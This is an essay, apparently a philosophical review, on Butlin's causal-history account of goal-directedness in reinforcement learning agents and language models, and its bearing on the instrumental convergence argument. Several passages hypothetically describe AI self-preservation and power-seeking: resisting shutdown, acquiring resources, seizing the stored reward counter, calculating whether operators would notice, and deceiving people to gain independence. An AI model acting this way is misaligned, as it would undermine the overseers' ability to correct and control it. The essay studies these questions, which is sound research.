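Even if DQN's norm is real, it may not be DQN's own. Engineers chose to reward high scores, and the only consequence for DQN if it plays badly is that they may retrain it or switch it off.

Barandiaran's work offers a way to develop this worry, though the papers discussed here are not replies to Butlin. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base norms on how a living thing keeps itself going now, instead of on its ancestors' history. The heart should pump because the other organs need it to in order to maintain themselves, and the heart needs them in turn. Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea to habits, which shape behaviour and are strengthened by it, so that each repetition makes the next more likely. They compare a single habit to a parasite. They hold that only a web of habits that depend on one another makes up a subject,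 and that the subject's norms come from what keeps the web together.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply similar standards to large language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents, partly because they do not generate their own norms or goals. DQN would probably fail for the same reason, since it learned how to get a high score, but someone else decided that a high score counted as success.

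One reply is that animals don't choose what rewards them either. Evolution made sweet things taste good to us, but we don't conclude that a child's wish for a biscuit belongs to evolution. A defender of self-maintenance can answer that sugar helps keep the child alive, whereas points do nothing for DQN. That is a fair point about what is at stake for each, but it doesn't show that norms can come only from self-maintenance. Shea allows contributions to an organism's persistence as one source of functions, alongside selection and learning.

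Butlin can also distinguish the overall standard from the standards for particular outputs. The engineers decided that DQN should score points, but DQN learned from its own play which button it should press on a given screen, which the engineers may not have known. Learning this way gives DQN some of the independence from its designers that Butlin means when he says agents should be autonomous.

*Against Organizational Functions* (2017) argues that theories based on self-maintenance assign functions too liberally and that three attempts to fix this fail. Boorse's leak illustrates the problem, because it helps to keep itself in existence. A theorist like Barandiaran can answer that the leak is not part of an organised whole whose parts maintain one another, but then has to say how much organisation is enough. Butlin faced a similar question about cumulative adaptation.

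The objection does establish that DQN has no stake in its own success. Someone who thinks a goal must matter to whoever has it should deny that DQN has one. Butlin sets aside Barandiaran's 2009 account because it is more specifically about biology. Butlin's own definition doesn't require anything to matter to the system.

### History, behaviour and unity of purpose

Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, uses a distinction that helps place Butlin's view among its rivals. Accounts of *outcome-directedness* concern only behaviour, such as whether a system reliably brings about a certain result, while accounts of *goal-directedness* concern whether the system has real internal representations of goals and ways to achieve them.

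Unlike either of these views, Butlin's requires a system with a goal to have a certain causal history. He thinks behaviour alone can't decide whether a system has a goal, since the supervised copy behaves like its original but has no goal. He also doesn't require a system to represent its goal, and a Monte Carlo system doesn't even need to represent the states its outputs lead to.

This makes his account difficult to apply to a system whose training we know little about. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that we have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems, and proposes combining the two kinds of evidence that Shea distinguishes. Its case study compared a language model's moves through a grid towards a target with the best possible moves, and also examined the model's internal representations. Results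 like these could tell us a good deal about how the model pursues the target, but on Butlin's view they could not by themselves show that it had a goal.

Shea's main claim is that agents need some coherence. A person at a buffet may want both to eat and to have their friends think well of them. If their priorities keep shifting, they may keep undoing what they have just done and achieve neither aim. Accounts based on behaviour already require some coherence, because we can't attribute a goal to a system whose behaviour has no consistent pattern. Accounts based on internal representations don't, since a system might represent several goals and calculate well about each while its actions work against one another. Shea therefore wants to add mechanisms for coherence as a further dimension of agency. He thinks systems need these mechanisms more as their ways of choosing behaviour become more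 complex.

Butlin's account includes part of what Shea asks for. It requires learning to promote one specific form of feedback, so a reinforcement learning system can weigh different outcomes on a single scale. If food brings a reward of 3 and approval brings 5, the trade-off between them stays the same from one moment to the next.

A single scale doesn't guarantee coherent behaviour, though. Imagine a partly trained system in a corridor. In room A its highest estimate is for going right, which takes it to room B, and in room B its highest estimate is for going left, which takes it back to A. If engineers stopped its training at this point, it would go back and forth indefinitely. It does badly by Shea's standard, because each move undoes the last, but by Butlin's it can still have the goal of getting more reward, provided that its moves come from the right sort of learning. Butlin can therefore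 say that the system is failing, whereas someone who looked only at its behaviour might conclude that its goal was to pace up and down. But the example also shows that we can predict little about what a system will do from knowing its goal in Butlin's sense.

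## What the account lends to the argument from instrumental convergence

Some researchers argue that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. They assume that such systems will have goals, and Butlin's account seems to support that assumption, though he never discusses their argument.

The argument goes back to two papers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without very careful design, because staying switched on and having more computing power would help it win. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means. Together, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

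1. Advanced AI systems will have final goals, which they pursue for their own sake.
2. For a wide range of final goals, the same few means make success more likely. They include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources.
3. A capable enough system will recognise these means and pursue them, unless something counteracts this tendency.
4. So advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to seek power.

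Butlin's account bears on premise 1. Omohundro makes that premise true by definition, since he counts a system as artificial intelligence only if it has goals and tries to achieve them by acting in the world. This leaves open which of the systems engineers build fit the definition, and a very good image classifier might not.

### A route to goals through training

Omohundro also argues that a system able to improve itself would get rid of inconsistencies in its preferences. Suppose a system would pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple. It can end up with the apple it started with and three pence less. He thinks a self-improving system would come to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

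The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to relying on this idea because we can describe practically any behaviour as maximising some utility function. We therefore learn little from such a description about what a powerful system would do.

Butlin's account avoids this dispute because it doesn't require agents to be consistent. The system that went back and forth in the corridor had a goal because of how it had learned, even though its moves undid each other. If developers train advanced systems by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, those systems will have goals in Butlin's sense, even if their choices are inconsistent. Developers have reasons to train systems this way, since, as Dung notes, there are strong financial and scientific incentives to build more agentic systems.

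The account also helps explain how different goals can lead to the same means. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and loses the ball if the paddle misses it. Two Q-learning systems could be trained on this game, one rewarded only for breaking red bricks and the other only for breaking blue ones. Although neither is rewarded for hitting the ball with the paddle, Q-learning passes credit back from the bricks to the paddle movements that made breaking them possible. Both systems therefore learn to keep the ball in play, which is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. This could not happen in AlexNet, because none of its answers is a means to anything later.

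### Having a goal without seeking power

These Breakout players have no means of seeking power outside the game. Each receives the picture on the screen and can move the paddle left, move it right or leave it alone. More computing time might improve its play, but it can't get more by moving the paddle. The screen doesn't show whether an engineer is about to unplug the computer, and the player has no output that would prevent it. Even skill at staying alive in one game may not carry over to another, since DQN loses the ability to play one game when engineers train it on the next.

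Giving a trained system a new output might not make much difference. Suppose engineers stop training a game-playing system and add a button that gives it more computing time. The system has never pressed the button, so its estimate of the value of pressing it doesn't depend on what the button does. If training resumed, the system might press the button by chance and learn that more points followed. A system with a good enough model of the world could instead work out what the button does before pressing it. The convergence argument relies mainly on this second possibility, because it predicts that capable systems will find useful means that nobody taught them.

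A system can have a goal in Butlin's sense without working anything out. One that plays Breakout entirely from habit can qualify, but premise 3 is about systems that recognise what would help them.

A system can also be dangerous without having a goal in Butlin's sense. If a reinforcement learning system had learned to gather resources, a system trained by supervised learning to copy it well would gather them too. Anyone worried about power-seeking would have the same reason to worry about both, even though Butlin thinks only the reinforcement learning system is an agent.

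Premise 3 faces another difficulty. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for many different goals from the claim that agents with those goals would pursue it. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing a task worth 10 points, so its expected score is 9. Extra resources would guarantee success and raise the expected score to 10. But if the system tries to get them, there is a 50% chance that its operators will notice and shut it down, leaving it with no points. Trying therefore has an expected score of only 5, so the system does better not to seek the resources, even though they would be useful.

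Butlin's account gives us a standard by which trying to get the resources would be a mistake. It doesn't establish whether the system will make that mistake, or that a system will seek power when doing so is the best option.

Dung offers a better guide to what else a system would need, because he treats agency as a matter of degree. At the minimal level, a system is goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and restores them after disturbances, so that ascribing goals to it helps us predict or understand what it does. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful stimuli, while a pocket calculator does not because it doesn't keep seeking any state. At the higher level, a system like R-Max chooses by goal-directed control rather than by habit.

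Dung considers minimal goal-directedness necessary for power-seeking, but thinks that autonomy, efficacy and planning matter as well. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help, and a system that plays video games has little of it because it acts only in a virtual world. For planning, Dung draws on Butlin's work and sets the minimum at a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which is what makes something an agent for Butlin. An AI that could disempower humanity would probably need more than this minimum, because it would have to make and carry out plans with many steps.

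Dung doesn't conclude that systems low on these scales are safe. People could use them to harm others, and a system that can act only through people might deceive them or find ways to become more independent.

### What is a trained system's goal?

Even if a system has a goal, we can't say which means would serve it until we know what the goal is. For DQN, the candidates include the game score and the number that records the score, which the learning algorithm receives as reward. In a game like Breakout, other things, such as keeping the ball in play, also correlated with reward throughout training.

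DQN's method of learning suggests that its goal is to raise the number. If a fault had raised the number without changing the score, DQN's estimates would have changed just as they do after a real point, and if the score had gone up without the number, DQN would have treated the move as unrewarded. But the function that the designers gave DQN's learning suggests that its goal is to raise the score, since they wanted it to play well. The difference matters to the convergence argument because a system that aimed at the number could benefit from taking control of the memory that stores it, while a system that aimed to score points in the game would gain nothing by doing that.

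Ngo explains part of the trouble by distinguishing a system's design objective from its own goals. The design objective is whatever its designers, or a process of selection, made it good at. Its own goals are what the system itself wants to achieve. Insects can maintain complicated societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, even though no insect has the goal of maintaining a society. Ngo thinks something similar is probably true of AlphaStar, a reinforcement learning system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It can be good at winning without understanding what winning is or how its moves contribute to it.

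Goals in Butlin's sense are closer to Ngo's design objectives than to what Ngo calls an agent's own goals. Butlin would say that AlphaStar has a goal because of its training, while Ngo would probably say that it has only a design objective. The two concepts aren't identical, though, since AlexNet has a design objective but no goal by Butlin's account.

The two ways of talking about goals can lead to different predictions. Suppose a system is trained to find a key in a maze, and during training the key is always in the top right-hand corner. The engineers then move the key, and the system walks past it to the corner. In Butlin's sense, its goal is still to get more reward, and it is failing. But "reach the corner" better describes what is steering its behaviour, and we need to know that to predict whether the system would seek more power and what it would do with it.

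Long-lasting power is useful only for goals that extend far enough into the future. Ngo points out that training always takes place in limited environments, so larger-scale goals would have to come from generalisation. For instance, a system that was always rewarded for accumulating resources might come to want as many resources as possible, anywhere. We can't use Butlin's account to predict whether this will happen, because it locates the goal in the training itself. If every training episode lasted five minutes, the resulting goal would cover only five minutes, and nothing the system could control an hour later would count towards it.

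### Language models that only predict text

In 2022 Butlin applied his account to large language models such as GPT-3, which learn from text to predict the next word. Nobody has to label the data, because the text shows which word came next. Otherwise the training closely resembles supervised learning, and the model's predictions don't affect the text it receives next. Butlin concludes that models with only this training are not agents.

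The conclusion is less obvious when such a model is writing text. Each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so an early word could make a later one possible. Butlin agrees that an agent's abilities could be useful here. But he argues that the model can't choose a word in order to make later ones possible unless it has both been trained with its outputs affecting its inputs and has some way to evaluate whole sequences.

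Some translation systems do compare sequences, using a method called beam search. Suppose the most likely first word has a probability of 0.6, but its best continuation has a probability of only 0.3, so the whole sentence has a probability of 0.18. Another first word has a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with a probability of 0.9, which gives that sentence a probability of 0.36. A system that chose one word at a time would start with the more likely word. With beam search, the system starts from a few likely first words, explores how each could continue, and picks the second sentence.

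This looks like giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. Butlin replies that the output is the whole sentence, and that the system doesn't choose it for its effect on any future input. His reply works for translation, where nothing happens between one word and the next. It would be less convincing if the system displayed each word before searching for the next. The search could be the same, but its outputs would be single words, and each would affect the next input. Butlin could still point out that the system learned only to predict text and was still only searching for a likely sentence. That seems a better reason for his verdict than the size of the output.

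Butlin also describes how a language model could become part of an agent. A chatbot that had learned from human dialogue might predict how a user would respond to each possible reply. If it could also evaluate the resulting conversations, and used both abilities to choose its replies, it would be choosing them for their instrumental value.

### Chatbots, language agents and desire

Butlin returned to the subject in "The agency in language agents" (*Inquiry*). Language agents combine a language model with components, such as a memory, that let it interact with an environment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that, among existing AI systems, these are the best candidates for having wellbeing. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters. Each character has a file of memories in ordinary English and uses a language model to reflect on them and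 plan its day. One character whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party invited others and collected their suggestions.

It may seem odd to call these characters agents, because language agents select their outputs by querying language models, according to the abstract of Butlin's paper on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work. His test, as summarised in the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, is again sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it responds to information about goals by modifying itself in ways that make it more likely to achieve them over several steps.

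According to the slides, a chatbot trained only to predict text is a borderline case on this test. It can pick up new patterns from its prompt, and the verdict depends on whether this is systematic enough to count as the right kind of learning. In 2022, the verdict was an unqualified "no". The Smallville characters are agents because their memories, reflections and lists of goals help them learn to choose useful outputs. Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts at a task, is the clearest case because its designers built it to find out what works and use that information.

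Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers also train by reinforcement learning from human ratings, count as agents, with a qualification. Each word affects what the chatbot can write next, so it can learn to choose words for the sake of the whole reply. But this training treats each prompt separately. If the chatbot asked a question that let it give a much better answer after the user replied, the question would get no credit for that answer. The chatbot's goal, in the sense of the 2022 paper, would therefore extend only to the end of the reply, which leaves little room for acquiring power to use later. If developers trained it on tasks lasting hundreds of steps, the goal would cover those steps too.

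Butlin accepts that language agents represent their goals, often in plain English, but he doesn't think this is enough for desire. The slides explain why with an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds, though he sees nothing good in it and it is unconnected to anything else he cares about, so he doesn't seem to have a reason to do it. Butlin therefore adds two conditions. A desire must play a part in practical reasoning, which succeeds when it selects actions that serve the system's objectives. It must also come from processes that tend to make a system's desires fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up one of two conflicting aims. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals.

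Butlin's chapter "Desire in AI" covers the question more broadly. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, learning similar to reinforcement learning has links with human and animal desires, and the chapter includes arguments on both sides.

Premise 3 doesn't obviously require desires. A character that represents the goal of holding a party and plans accordingly will look for guests, whether or not it wants the party in any richer sense. Butlin's condition about practical reasoning is more relevant. A language model might be working out what would make the party a success, or only imitating what a person with that goal would do. The results would usually look similar. But if locking everyone else's front doors were the most effective way to fill the party, a system searching for the best means might do it, while a good imitation of an ordinary host wouldn't.

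### Testing for instrumental preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for instrumental structure in the stated preferences of language models, using 20 simple two-step processes, each with two starting states and two outcomes. For example, the first starting state might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20%. A model that values the good outcome at 10, the bad one at 0, and the starting states only for what they lead to should value the starting states at 7 and 2. The researchers measured how far each model's values were from the closest pattern of this kind.

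They found that the models' values increasingly fitted such a pattern and concluded that language models value some outcomes as means to others. They also found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more often gave the answer they valued most when responding to open-ended questions.

This is evidence that the models' preferences are consistent across two steps, but the models didn't have to carry out a plan or recover from a setback. The grid experiment in the last section came closer to testing pursuit, because the model had to make a series of moves towards a target.

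*Utility Engineering* doesn't measure goals in Butlin's sense either. People generally prefer a 70% chance of something good to a 20% chance, so a model that had only learned to predict human writing might give the right pattern of answers. DQN, which does have a goal in his sense, couldn't take the test.
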